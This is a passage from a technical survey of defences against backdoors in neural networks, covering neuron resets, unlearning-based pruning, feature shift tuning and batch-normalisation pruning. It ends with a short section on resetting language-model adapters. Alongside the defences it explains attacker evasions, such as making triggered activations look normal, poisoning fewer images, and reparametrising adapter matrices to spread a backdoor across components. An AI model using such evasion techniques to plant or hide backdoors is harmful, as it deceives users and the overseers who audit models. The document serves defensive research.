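The experiments used a different version that avoids this problem. It scores each neuron by the gap in its average activation between examples to which the network gives a probability above 0.9 and examples to which it gives a probability below 0.1. It then resets the highest-scoring neurons, by default 3% of each layer. In version A of the toy network, the target class has a probability above 0.99 with the trigger and about 0.02 without it. If NONE sorted examples by this probability, the trigger neuron would have a gap of 10 and the benign neurons would have none. The score would then be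 a rough estimate of trigger-activated change (TAC) that a defender could compute without knowing the trigger.

### Results against planted backdoors

Wang and colleagues reduced the average ASR across the attacks in their main experiments from 93.34% to 1.91%. The table gives individual results on CIFAR-10. Its last two rows are for natural backdoors, which appear in networks trained on clean data.

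| Backdoor | BA / ASR without defence (%) | BA / ASR with NONE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (*BadNets*) | 94.1 / 100 | 93.6 / 1.1 |
| Label-consistent | 94.7 / 83.4 | 94.0 / 2.1 |
| Blended pattern | 94.6 / 99.9 | 94.2 / 0.9 |
| Fence-like pattern (SIG) | 94.3 / 99.1 | 93.8 / 1.1 |
| Photo filter | 91.1 / 99.3 | 89.9 / 1.2 |
| WaNet | 94.4 / 96.7 | 92.2 / 0.7 |
| Natural, NiN network | 91.0 / 87.6 | 86.9 / 34.2 |
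| Natural, VGG16 network | 90.8 / 71.9 | 81.8 / 31.5 |

An ASR of about 1% on the planted backdoors is close to what ordinary errors would produce. A model with no backdoor, a BA of 93.6% and errors spread evenly over the classes would have an ASR of about 0.7%.

NONE also removed the effect of triggers that the theorem does not cover, including WaNet and the photo filter. This supports the method but is evidence against the theorem as the explanation for why it works. NONE also worked with other activation functions. With Softplus, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the ASR fell from 100% to 2.1%, though the BA fell by 2.9 points. Softplus's output is always above zero, so counting how often a neuron is positive would be useless. Wang and colleagues suspect that trained networks mostly operate where such functions are nearly linear.

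NONE lowered the BA by only 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points for the planted backdoors in the table. Training took 8.6% longer than usual. On a larger dataset of 100,000 training images in 200 classes, NONE lowered the ASR from 99.65% to 1.98% and the BA from 85.12% to 83.46%. DBD, a defence that splits training into three stages, left similar ASRs on the six planted attacks in the table, but its BA was lower in every case and it took about six times as long.

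### Backdoors without an attacker

Natural backdoors were harder to remove. NONE reduced their ASR by more than half, but about a third of triggered inputs were still classified as the target class. Five other defences did much worse, leaving the ASR at 86% to 88% in the NiN network and 64% to 73% in VGG16.

BA also fell more, by 4.1 points in NiN and 9.0 in VGG16. These networks had clean training data, so a defender might lose this much BA by using NONE when there is no attack. Part of the difference may come from the network types, since most of the experiments with planted backdoors used ResNet-18. But resetting a fixed share of every layer also resets neurons that the normal task needs when there are few or no harmful ones.

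Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, give a reason why natural backdoors might survive resets. They searched 54 ordinary models from trusted sources and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In an official VGG16 model, a patch covering 0.9% of the image caused the model to classify 93.8% of the test images as the target class. Nobody plants these triggers, so researchers have to search for one that works, and a natural backdoor's ASR depends partly on how good that search is.

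Tao and colleagues trace natural backdoors mainly to the training data. They trained three networks, each on a random 80% of the same dataset, and searched for a patch trigger in each. Every trigger also worked in the other two networks, with an ASR of 81% to 96%. The networks had evidently learned the same misleading features. If ordinary examples teach these features, a network can relearn them after a reset, and there are no poisoned examples to discard.

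Tao and colleagues found that fine-pruning and two other methods of repairing a finished model hardly removed natural backdoors. Retraining a model on triggers generated during training worked better. It lowered the ASR of natural patch triggers on CIFAR-10 from 95% to 27%, and the BA from 93.1% to 91.0%. A composite trigger still had an ASR of 100%. Tao and colleagues did not test NONE, and their networks and searches differed from those in the NONE experiments, so the 27% is not evidence that retraining is better than NONE.

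### Large triggers and disguised activations

NONE failed when the trigger was large. The ASR after the defence was 1.07% with a 3 by 3 pixel trigger but 99.82% with a 20 by 20 pixel trigger. The larger trigger would cover 39% of a 32 by 32 pixel image, the size used in CIFAR-10.

The theorem does not predict this failure, because it applies to a mask of any size. The failure may occur because a large patch activates many neurons, as in version B of the toy network, and these overlap with the neurons that recognise ordinary objects. Resetting 3% of each layer might then leave most of the signal intact. Wang and colleagues tried larger fractions, but with the 3 by 3 trigger, so their results do not test this explanation. The composite attack would be another good test, since its trigger takes up half the image and its linearity score is the lowest of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues measured.

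An attacker can also try to hide the trigger's effect on the neurons. NONE assumes that the attacker only supplies data, but Wang and colleagues also tested it against an attacker who controls training. This attacker trained a VGG16 network to produce the attacker's output while keeping its internal activations similar with and without the trigger, then gave the network and the data to a defender using NONE. The defence reduced the ASR from close to 100% to 68% when the attacker put the least weight on similar activations, and to 95% with the most weight.

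Liu and colleagues had described the same kind of countermeasure against pruning. It exploits a weakness shared by all defences that look for unusual activations. The size of the effect is less clear here, because every reported run includes some pressure towards similar activations. NONE may have failed partly because it was applied to a network that already contained a fully trained backdoor. Still, the defence became steadily less effective as the attacker increased the pressure, which suggests that making activations similar did help the attack.

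### Resetting neurons or deleting examples

NONE both resets neurons and filters the training data, so its low ASRs do not by themselves show that resetting neurons removes backdoors. A network trained from the start on data with all poisoned examples removed would never learn the planted backdoor. But NONE filters the data after some training, when the network may have already learned the trigger.

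An experiment that Zhang and colleagues designed for another purpose helps to separate the two effects. They trained a ResNet-18 for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 data poisoned with a patch trigger, then for 100 epochs on clean data alone. This amounts to deleting every poisoned example without resetting any neurons. The ASR was 100% after each stage, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 91%.

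They explain this persistence by the angle between two gradients, the directions in which training would change the weights to improve the backdoor and the normal task. The angle was about 73 degrees at the end of this experiment, fairly close to a right angle, so training on clean images mostly moves the weights in directions that have little effect on the response to the trigger. At least for this attack, deleting examples after the backdoor has formed is therefore not enough, and a defense has to disturb the weights that carry it.

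The results of testing NONE's resetting fraction are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues varied the share of neurons reset in each layer from 0.5% to 15%, with other settings fixed. The ASR changed with the fraction up to about 3% and then stayed flat, while the BA continued to fall as they reset more neurons. They conclude that 3% is enough to include almost all the neurons that carry the backdoor. That is plausible for a 3 by 3 patch, but the flat ASR could also mean that the resets disrupted enough of the route that the remaining backdoor neurons had no visible effect.

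Resetting can fail when the filter misses poisoned examples. This happened in a label-specific attack, in which the trigger makes the model assign inputs from each class to the next class instead of sending all inputs to a single target. Wang and colleagues varied the share of neurons in each layer that NONE uses to identify suspicious examples. The ASR stayed at about 1% with the top 10% or fewer, but rose to 41% with the top 30%, 60% with the top half and 72% with all the neurons. The additional neurons were mostly insensitive to the trigger, so they added noise and made the selection less accurate.

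These runs still reset 3% of each layer, yet the backdoor survived or returned, probably because the network relearned it from the remaining poisoned examples. Relearning can be quick. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network on poisoned data in the ordinary way, the patch had an ASR of 100% after 10 epochs, when accuracy on clean images was only 71%. The BA in the label-specific runs stayed between 93.1% and 93.4%, so a defender could not have told from it that her filter was failing.

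For the attack with a single target class, the ASR stayed at about 1% regardless of the share of neurons NONE used. Wang and colleagues think the poisoned examples in this attack were so conspicuous that even a noisy selection found them, so the low ASR does not show that resets suffice against this attack.

Natural backdoors provide weaker evidence that resetting neurons has an effect of its own. The training data contained no poisoned examples, yet the ASR fell from 88% to 34% in one network and from 72% to 31% in the other. However, NONE also discards examples from clean data, and these may include the ones from which the network learns the misleading feature most strongly.

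A direct test would train the same network twice on the same poisoned data, once with resets but no deletions and once with deletions but no resets. The parameter tests did neither, since the smallest resetting fraction was 0.5% and NONE still discarded examples even with the least accurate selection. Zhang and colleagues did not include NONE in their comparison of 12 defences, so their work supports part of its reasoning but does not replicate its results. The available evidence suggests that the two steps depend on each other, with resetting weakening a backdoor the network has already learned and deletion preventing the network from relearning it from the data.

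## Resetting parts of a finished model

A defender with a finished model usually cannot record how the neurons respond to poisoned examples the way NONE does during training. She can still reset part of the network and then fine-tune it on clean data to repair the damage. She can either look for suspicious neurons throughout the network and reset only those, or reset the output layer, since every signal has to pass through it to affect the prediction.

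The toy network shows why the first option depends on how many neurons carry the trigger's signal. In version A, zeroing the one trigger neuron lowers the target class's score from 10 to 0, and the correct class wins with 4. In version B, zeroing each trigger neuron lowers the score by only 2. After three are zeroed, the target and correct classes are tied at 4, so the defender has to zero four of the five.

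She also has to pick the right neurons. Suppose she zeroes five of version B's nine. If four are trigger neurons and one is benign, the correct class wins 3 to 2. If only three are trigger neurons, the target class wins 4 to 2. Choosing five at random would stop the attack one time in six, so she needs a good way to rank the neurons.

### Ranking neurons by unlearning

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, propose a method called Two-Stage Backdoor Defense (TSBD), which ranks neurons by training a copy of the network in reverse. Using clean images, the defender adjusts the copy's weights to increase its errors until its accuracy has fallen to 10%, the level of guessing with ten classes. This step is called clean unlearning. For each neuron k, she then adds up how far its weights have moved:

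NWC_k = Σ_i |θ_ki(after) − θ_ki(before)|.

For example, if a neuron's three weights go from 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 to 0.9, −0.1 and 0.1, its neuron weight change (NWC) is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.5.

The defender discards the copy and returns to the original network. She selects the 15% of neurons with the largest NWC and zeroes the 70% of their weights that changed most. In the second stage, she fine-tunes the network on the same clean images.

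Lin and colleagues also ran the reverse training on triggered images, in networks with four different backdoors, to check whether clean images expose the neurons that serve a trigger. The neurons that changed most tended to be the same with both kinds of image. During reverse training on clean images, the neurons' responses to triggered images rose, while their responses to clean images changed little. Lin and colleagues infer that the backdoor neurons, which are already very active, grow stronger and suppress the signals for the correct class. This explanation is incomplete, because a stronger response to triggered images cannot by itself cause mistakes on clean ones.

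Min, Pham and Sun (2024) give a more convincing reason in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*. Reverse training has to make the network misclassify clean images. A backdoor already provides a strong route to a wrong class, so strengthening that route is an easy way to increase the errors. But this requires the backdoor neurons to respond at least slightly to clean images. In the toy network, their activation on clean images is exactly zero, so changing their outgoing weights does not affect the error. Clean unlearning would leave these neurons unchanged, and NWC would rank them last.

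The best support for the ranking comes from experiments by Lin and colleagues, who compared it with the ranking by trigger-activated change (TAC). NWC matched the TAC ranking better than four other methods did, regardless of the share of neurons selected. One of those methods was average activation on clean inputs, which fine-pruning uses. When Lin and colleagues replaced it with NWC in fine-pruning, the ASR fell for most attacks and the BA hardly changed.

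### What zeroing and fine-tuning each contribute

In the main tests of TSBD, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training data, and the defender had clean data equal to 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, TSBD lowered the average ASR from 97.3% to 2.2%, while the average BA rose from 91.3% to 91.7%. Fine-tuning without a reset left the average ASR at 34.8%, and the ASR for a blended trigger at 96.1%. On Tiny-ImageNet, TSBD lowered the ASR of six attacks to between 0.1% and 2.3%, but BA fell by 2 to 3.5 points.

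The next table shows the two stages separately for four attacks on CIFAR-10. The low-frequency attack uses a smooth pattern, and SSBA hides a different, nearly invisible pattern in each image.

| BA / ASR (%) | Reset only | Reset and ordinary fine-tuning | Reset and fine-tuning with a gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 80.9 / 0 | 90.7 / 1.7 | 90.7 / 1.4 |
| Blended trigger | 82.7 / 0 | 91.4 / 6.4 | 91.6 / 2.6 |
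| Low-frequency | 82.4 / 0 | 91.5 / 5.6 | 91.2 / 2.6 |
| SSBA | 83.1 / 0 | 91.1 / 7.6 | 91.6 / 1.7 |

The reset stopped all four attacks but lowered BA by around ten points. Ordinary fine-tuning recovered most of the BA but also raised the ASR again, to as much as 7.6%. Normal errors in a network with a BA of 91% would account for about one point of this. The rest suggests that fine-tuning partly rebuilt the backdoor from weights that the reset had left in place, since the clean images contained no trigger. A low ASR at this stage does not show whether more training would restore more of the backdoor.

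The penalty in the last column is meant to limit this return. Lin and colleagues had noticed that neurons in backdoored networks have larger gradients than the same neurons in clean networks. They call this greater "activeness", but it concerns how strongly the training loss reacts to the weights, which is different from a neuron's activation. For a normal training loss L, they minimise

L + λ‖∇L‖,

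where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient. This favours weights at which small changes have little effect on the loss. The exact calculation would need second derivatives, so they approximate it. At each step they compute the gradient at the current weights and again after a short trial step that increases the loss, then use a weighted average of the two.

The size of the training steps mattered more than the penalty. With a learning rate of 0.01, the average ASR was 2.2%. It rose to 7.1% at 0.001 and to 15.4% at 0.0001, where the low-frequency attack still worked on 37% of images. Smaller steps keep the network closer to its old weights, which may be why more of the backdoor returned. The rate of 0.001 gave the highest BA, 92.5% compared with 91.7% for 0.01, so a defender who could measure only BA would choose it despite its higher ASR.

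Lin and colleagues also tested which weights to zero. They kept resetting neurons until the ASR was at most 0.05%, then measured BA before fine-tuning. Zeroing every weight of the selected neurons left a BA of 70% to 76%. Zeroing the 70% of weights that had changed most in each neuron left 64% to 79%. Pooling the weights of all the selected neurons and zeroing the 70% that had changed most overall left 81% to 83%, probably because this zeroes more weights in the neurons most involved in the backdoor and fewer in the others.

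However, the final result depended surprisingly little on how many neurons Lin and colleagues reset. The ASR stayed low and the BA high as the share varied from 1% to 90%, which they credit to fine-tuning. Because the results were so similar, it is hard to tell how much the precise selection of neurons contributes. A control that reset the same number of randomly chosen neurons would settle this, but they do not report one.

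TSBD was less effective when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. Lin and colleagues suspect that the weights of backdoor neurons change less noticeably during unlearning in this case.

### Resetting individual output neurons

ULRL ("unlearn and relearn"), a method by Min, Pham and Sun, also begins with clean unlearning but examines only the neurons of the output layer, one for each class. It flags neurons whose weights changed much more than the median, then returns to the original network and gives the flagged neurons small random weights.

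The method is therefore a compromise between resetting selected neurons and resetting the output layer. It also avoids the main difficulty of version B of the toy network, because all five trigger neurons feed the target class's logit. Replacing the weights into that logit with values near zero weakens all five connections at once. The network also loses its ability to recognise real images of the target class, which fine-tuning has to restore.

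During this fine-tuning, ULRL adds a penalty to the normal loss:

α Σ_{i∈S} (w_i · w_i^old) / (‖w_i‖ ‖w_i^old‖).

S is the set of flagged neurons, w_i is a neuron's new weight vector and w_i^old is its original one. Each term is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The penalty therefore pushes the new weights towards the opposite of the old ones, so features that once raised the target class's logit tend to lower it. ULRL updates the rest of the network in the usual way.

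Min, Pham and Sun illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 network that assigned images with a blended trigger to class 0. Unlearning changed the weights of output neurons 0 and 6 most, with scores of 23.2 and 12.4 against a threshold of 3.5. They reset both neurons, which have 1,026 parameters in total. The ASR was still 28% after three epochs of fine-tuning but had fallen to 0.5% by the eighth, when the BA was 90.4%. Much of the removal took place during fine-tuning, when the earlier layers could change too, whereas in TSBD the reset brings the ASR to zero and fine-tuning slightly raises it.

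ULRL lowered the average ASR of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98% to about 1%, using 500 clean images. It was less reliable on a different architecture, VGG19, where the average ASR after the defense was 12.7%, with 25.7% for WaNet and 36.9% for SSBA. Min, Pham and Sun report that a higher learning rate removed some of the remaining backdoors in VGG19, but a defender who cannot measure ASR would not know to use one. They did not test the random reset and the penalty separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

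### When retraining the output layer is enough

If the output layer turns the trigger's features into a prediction, a defender might need to change only that layer. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. They used linear probing, which retrains the existing output layer on clean data while keeping all earlier layers fixed.

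At poisoning rates of 10% or more, linear probing lowered the ASR to below 5% for a patch, a blended trigger and SSBA, and the BA fell by at most 2.5 points. At rates of 5% or less, it failed against all three, except at 0.5% for SSBA, where the ASR was already fairly low before any defence. Linear probing still worked against the label-consistent attack at 5%, but not at lower rates. Fine-tuning the whole network followed much the same pattern. An attacker could therefore make the backdoor harder to remove by poisoning fewer images.

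Min, Qin and colleagues explain this by the positions of the features, which are the activations that enter the output layer. In their two-dimensional maps of these features for the blended trigger, the triggered images formed a separate group from real images of the target class when 10% of the data was poisoned, but mixed with them when only 1% was poisoned.

The difference matters because the output layer can only weigh the features it receives. In the toy network, no clean image activates the trigger neurons. If the output layer were reset to small weights, training on clean images would not connect these neurons strongly to the target class, so the attack would fail. But if real images of the target class activate the same neurons as the trigger, any output layer that recognises those images must give these neurons large weights towards that class, so it will also assign triggered images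 to it.

Separate features make it possible to remove the backdoor, but linear probing may not remove it. In the toy network, linear probing would leave the trigger neurons' outgoing weights at 1, because neurons that do not activate on clean images do not affect the clean training loss. Linear probing may work in real networks because their features overlap slightly and because Min, Qin and colleagues used large learning rates of 0.3 to 0.7, which can change the weights substantially.

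The results at high poisoning rates also depend on the experimental settings. Min, Qin and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning removed a blended trigger at a poisoning rate of 10%. Lin and colleagues, who used different networks and training settings, found an ASR of 96% after fine-tuning with the same type of trigger and poisoning rate. A poisoning rate above 10% therefore does not guarantee that fine-tuning will remove a backdoor.

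### Forcing the features to move

The maps are only suggestive, since such projections distort distances. Min, Qin and colleagues obtained better evidence by changing how far the features could move. In one variant, they gave the output layer random weights and fine-tuned the whole network. In another, they kept the random weights fixed and trained only the earlier layers, so the features had to change to fit an arbitrary output layer. The table compares these variants at a poisoning rate of 1%. The last row shows their final method, Feature Shift Tuning (FST).

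| BA / ASR (%) | Visible patch | Blended trigger | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.5 / 100 | 95.1 / 98.1 | 94.8 / 79.5 | 94.3 / 99.2 |
| Output layer retrained | 94.0 / 100 | 94.5 / 99.0 | 94.2 / 82.4 | 94.2 / 100 |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 92.1 / 99.8 | 93.0 / 82.4 | 92.6 / 30.2 | 92.7 / 94.8 |
| New output layer, whole network fine-tuned | 93.4 / 16.7 | 93.9 / 61.2 | 93.5 / 21.0 | 93.5 / 89.9 |
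| New output layer fixed, other layers fine-tuned | 91.6 / 3.2 | 92.0 / 8.5 | 92.0 / 5.6 | 91.7 / 65.0 |
| FST | 92.8 / 0.0 | 93.6 / 0.2 | 93.3 / 0.6 | 93.5 / 0.3 |

Resetting the output layer and then training the whole network left much of the backdoor in place, because the new layer adapted to the old features. Freezing the random output layer forced the features to change more and reduced the ASR further, but it also lowered BA because that layer could not adapt to the task.

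FST lets the output layer learn but discourages it from returning to its old weights. Write φ for the earlier layers, θ for their weights, w for the weights of the output layer and w^old for their original values. After giving w random values, FST solves

minimise over θ and w: average of L(wᵀφ(θ; x), y) + α⟨w, w^old⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w^old‖.

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The inner product ⟨w, w^old⟩ multiplies each new weight by the corresponding old one and adds the products. If the old weights were 2 and 1, keeping them gives an inner product of 5, changing them to −1 and 2 gives 0, and reversing them to −2 and −1 gives −5. Minimizing the second term therefore pushes the weights to point away from the old ones. Without the constraint on length, training could lower this term indefinitely by making the weights larger, for instance −20 and −10, which give −50.

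This affects the features because the earlier layers have to adjust to the changed output layer. If a feature used to count in favour of a class and now counts against it, the network misclassifies clean images of that class until the earlier layers represent them differently. The clean data contain no triggered images, so nothing makes the features of those images change in the same way. Min, Qin and colleagues mapped the features after applying FST, and the maps showed that the triggered images had become separate from the target class.

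Their test of α supports this explanation. When they raised α from 0 to 0.1, the ASR of a patch and a blended trigger fell rapidly to below 5%. Larger values kept the ASR below 4% and lowered BA by less than 1.5 points. FST has the same random output layer and the same limit on its length when α = 0, so the reduction must come from the penalty.

FST fixes the length of w, so only a change of direction can alter its inner product. This counts against Min, Pham and Sun's argument that the inner product mainly reflects the size of the weights and leaves out their direction, which ULRL's cosine penalty is meant to correct. More importantly, ULRL resets and penalises only the flagged output neurons, while FST treats the entire output layer as suspicious.

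### How well Feature Shift Tuning works

Min, Qin and colleagues tested FST on CIFAR-10 in 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate. The poisoning rates were 5% or less, and the clean data amounted to 2% of the training set. The average ASR fell from 87.8% to 0.5%, with a maximum of 3.1% after FST, and the average BA fell from 94.1% to 93.1%. On German traffic signs, FST reduced the ASR from 82.1% to 0.4%, while fine-tuning the whole network with a new output layer left it at 67%. With that simpler method, the ASR rose again as training continued, but with FST it stayed low. Min, Qin and colleagues interpret the rise as the network recovering the backdoor's features.

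FST also worked against attacks designed to hide the trigger's features among those of the target class. One of them trains the network to minimise the difference between clean and triggered features. In six tests of this attack, the ASR was between 59% and 99.5% before FST and below 1% afterwards. The NONE method had failed against a similar countermeasure. FST does not have to find unusual neurons, so an attacker gains less by making them look normal.

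How well the method works depends on which layers are treated as the classifier. In VGG19, several linear layers follow the image filters, and applying FST to the last one alone did not remove the backdoors. Min, Qin and colleagues extended the penalty to all the linear layers, which lowered the average ASR to 6.2%. Some backdoors still partly survived. One attack that adds a wave-like pattern to the image kept an ASR of 18% at a poisoning rate of 1%.

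In larger networks that had learned general image features before the attack, fine-tuning with a new output layer was nearly enough to remove the backdoor. The researchers took a Swin transformer pre-trained on a large image collection and trained it further on poisoned Tiny-ImageNet data. Giving it a new output layer and fine-tuning the whole network lowered the average ASR from 95.4% to 1.9%, and FST lowered it to 0.2%. Both lowered BA by around five points. The new output layer may have worked so well because the short poisoned training changed the existing features relatively little, leaving much of the backdoor in or near the output layer. This simpler reset can work even when the poisoning rate is low.

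### How much clean data fine-tuning needs

Fine-tuning has to replace whatever useful knowledge the reset destroyed, so a larger reset generally calls for more data. For TSBD, the amount of clean data had more effect on BA than on ASR. On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues obtained these averages:

| Clean images | Average BA (%) | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2 | 3.0 |
| 2,500 | 91.7 | 2.2 |
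| 500 | 89.6 | 2.9 |
| 250 | 86.4 | 2.9 |

ULRL also needs enough data to work well. With 50 or 100 images, it left several attacks partly working, including WaNet and SSBA. Min, Pham and Sun suspect that unlearning on so few images does not reliably identify the backdoor's neurons. They recommend 500 to 1,000 images for CIFAR-10 and saw no steady improvement beyond that.

FST has no search step. Min, Qin and colleagues report an overall ASR below 2% on CIFAR-10 with 50 clean images. But that still provides about five images for each of the ten classes, and the new output layer has much more to learn when there are more classes.

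Min, Pham and Sun tested FST using 1% of the training set as clean data, or about five images per class on both CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet. FST lowered the average ASR to 0.5% on CIFAR-100 and 3.1% on Tiny-ImageNet, but it also severely reduced BA. On Tiny-ImageNet, BA fell by about 33 points with FST and 1.7 with ULRL. These averages exclude one attack whose network classified only 2% of clean images correctly before any defence, so almost any retraining would have improved it.

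FST's original tests used five times as much clean data on these datasets, as well as a pre-trained transformer. The comparison therefore does not contradict those results, but it shows the advantage of keeping the output weights of classes that appear clean. On CIFAR-10, with 500 images, or about 50 per class, FST did not lower the average BA. Its average ASR was 11.4%, mostly because it left the low-frequency attack at 32% and another attack, which designs its trigger to excite chosen neurons, at 52%. FST's original tests did not include either attack.

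Results for rival methods should also be treated with caution. Lin and colleagues and Min, Pham and Sun both applied fine-pruning to a CIFAR-10 network with a blended trigger, an initial BA of 93.47% and an initial ASR of 99.92%. Lin and colleagues reported a final ASR of 99%, while Min, Pham and Sun reported 10%. Each team's pruning and fine-tuning setup evidently mattered a great deal. Lin and colleagues did not test FST, and Min, Pham and Sun did not test TSBD, so neither paper compares all three methods.

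### Resetting a language model's adapter

These experiments all used image classifiers. In a language model with a low-rank adapter, a defender can reset the added parameters without changing the original ones. The adapted layer uses W + UV, where W is the original weight matrix and UV is the adapter's update, so setting U to zero restores W exactly. This removes the backdoor completely and requires no clean data if the backdoor entered only through the adapter. Resetting the adapter cannot remove a backdoor that was already in W, and a backdoor built into the computational graph can survive even a reset of every weight.

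A full reset also removes everything useful that the adapter had learned. The user then has to train a new adapter on data she trusts, which may be what she was trying to avoid by downloading one. Full resets are a good baseline for more selective methods. A defence that resets only part of an adapter should preserve more of its useful behaviour than a new adapter trained on the same clean data, or remove the backdoor with less computation.

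Selective resets face a difficulty that comes from the structure of the adapter. A rank-8 adapter is a sum of eight parts,

UV = u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + … + u_8 v_8,

where u_k is a column of U and v_k is a row of V. If the first part carried the whole backdoor, zeroing u_1 would remove it, as in version A of the toy network. But an attacker can choose any invertible 8 by 8 matrix M and publish UM and M⁻¹V instead. Their product is still UV, so the model behaves identically, yet the backdoor may now be spread over all eight parts.

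A ranking based on the individual entries of U and V can therefore change even when the model does not. The defender can avoid this by ranking parts of the product UV, for example with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components in a standard way. This prevents the attacker from hiding the backdoor by writing the same adapter with a different U and V, but the backdoor and the useful behaviour may still share components. Zeroing the shared components would damage both, and the defender would again need clean data to repair the model.

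## Correcting normalisation and limiting activations

A defender can change the signals that pass between layers without changing the weights. One way is to correct batch normalisation's stored statistics, which may come partly from poisoned examples. Another is to cap neurons' activations while the model runs.

### The trace of poisoned data in the stored statistics

Write m and v for the mean and variance that batch normalisation stored for a neuron during training. If a share ρ of the training inputs carried a trigger, these values describe a mixture of clean and triggered signals. Write m_c and v_c for the mean and variance of the clean signals, and m_t and v_t for those of the triggered signals. The stored values are then

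m = (1 − ρ) m_c + ρ m_t,

v = (1 − ρ) v_c + ρ v_t + ρ (1 − ρ)(m_t − m_c)².

The trigger hardly affects a benign neuron, so its stored mean and variance stay close to their clean values. Now suppose a backdoor neuron's clean signals have mean 0 and variance 1, 10% of the training inputs carry the trigger, and the trigger raises the signal by 10 without changing its variance. This rise is in effect the neuron's trigger-activated change (TAC). The stored mean is then 0.1 × 10 = 1 instead of 0, and the stored variance is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 10 instead of 1.

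The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero if they are identical. If both distributions are normal (bell-shaped), the divergence of the clean signals from the stored statistics is

D = ½ ln(v / v_c) + (v_c + (m_c − m)²) / (2v) − ½.

In the example, this is 1.15 + 0.10 − 0.50 = 0.75.

Recomputing the mean and variance from clean images, the obvious remedy, makes the trigger's signal larger in this example. Leaving aside its learned scale and shift, the layer turns a signal x into (x − m) / √v, where m is the mean and v is the variance. A triggered signal of 10 becomes (10 − 1) / √10, or about 2.8, with the stored values, but stays at 10 with the clean ones.

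Clean signals grow by the same factor, so the triggered signal is ten clean standard deviations above the clean mean in both cases. The change could still disturb the backdoor, because training fitted the later layers to the old scale. But re-estimation does not specifically target the trigger's signal, so it may not break the route on its own. The mismatch is more useful for helping to identify which neurons carry the backdoor.

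### Pruning the neurons with the largest mismatch

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, use this clue in a method called BNP (batch-normalisation statistics-based pruning). The defender runs clean images through the network and calculates D for every neuron. In each layer, she deletes the neurons for which

D_k > D̄ + u s,

where D̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of D in that layer. Zheng and colleagues set u to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for Tiny-ImageNet. BNP needs neither the trigger nor any retraining. With 500 images it took 0.39 seconds, compared with about 12 seconds for fine-tuning.

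The rule limits how many neurons the defender can delete, because fewer than a tenth of any set of numbers can lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. In a layer of 512 channels, BNP with u = 3 can therefore delete at most 51. If an attacker spread the trigger's signal over a larger part of the layer, as in version B of the toy network, some backdoor neurons would remain.

The next table gives BA and ASR for ResNet-18 networks with 10% of the training data poisoned. The reflection attack adds a faint second image, like a reflection in a window, and the input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each image.

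| BA / ASR (%) | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, BNP | Tiny-ImageNet, no defence | Tiny-ImageNet, BNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 93.9 / 100 | 93.6 / 1.6 | 61.4 / 97.4 | 61.6 / 1.6 |
| Visible patch, each class to the next | 94.6 / 93.9 | 94.3 / 0.7 | – | – |
| Label-consistent | 95.0 / 98.8 | 94.1 / 7.0 | 65.6 / 56.6 | 64.9 / 0.1 |
| WaNet | 94.1 / 99.7 | 94.1 / 3.4 | 61.5 / 100 | 61.6 / 0.0 |
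| Blended trigger | 94.2 / 99.6 | 94.2 / 2.7 | 62.9 / 99.8 | 60.8 / 0.9 |
| Reflection | 94.2 / 98.4 | 93.7 / 6.5 | 53.3 / 80.6 | 52.4 / 23.8 |
| Input-aware | 93.9 / 97.9 | 93.2 / 0.6 | 61.4 / 98.3 | 61.3 / 0.6 |
| SSBA | – | – | 66.5 / 99.8 | 64.6 / 0.0 |

These are strong results for a method that does no retraining. On Tiny-ImageNet, five other defences left WaNet with an ASR of 87% to 100%. But Zheng and colleagues overstate their success when they say BNP eliminated the CIFAR-10 backdoors, with an ASR below 1%. It reached that level against only two of the seven attacks. They also say it totally removed the Tiny-ImageNet backdoors, although the reflection trigger still worked on almost a quarter of the images.

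BNP needs very little clean data because it only estimates a mean and a variance for each neuron. On CIFAR-10, ten images in total were enough to defend against the patch, label-consistent and blended attacks. The reflection attack required more. Zheng and colleagues suggest that its clean and triggered signals have more similar means and variances, which makes the mismatch harder to detect.

A lower poisoning rate should have the same effect. In the worked example, D falls from 0.75 to 0.10 if 1% of the training inputs carry the trigger, and to 0.002 at 0.1%, even though the trigger's signal is just as strong. A small patch also reduces D, because batch normalisation in an image network averages each channel over all positions in the image. If the patch excites the channel at one position in sixteen, a poisoning rate of 10% counts as only 0.6%, and D is about 0.05. Errors in the estimated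 means and variances could hide a mismatch of that size.

An attacker who supplies a finished model could also remove the clue by first recomputing the stored statistics on clean images. By the calculation above, this would not necessarily weaken the backdoor. Zheng and colleagues tested only attacks that poison the training data, not ones that edit the weights directly.

A defender who has the poisoned training set can look for the mixture directly. Zheng and colleagues' second method rescales each neuron's signals to variance 1 and deletes neurons whose signals have unusually low differential entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a continuous quantity is. Among distributions with variance 1, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, about 1.42. The mixture in the worked example has an entropy of about 0.59 after rescaling, because most of its values lie in two narrow clusters.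 On CIFAR-10, this method lowered the ASR to between 0.6% and 8.9%, and the reflection attack was again the hardest to stop.

### Moving triggered signals back to their clean range

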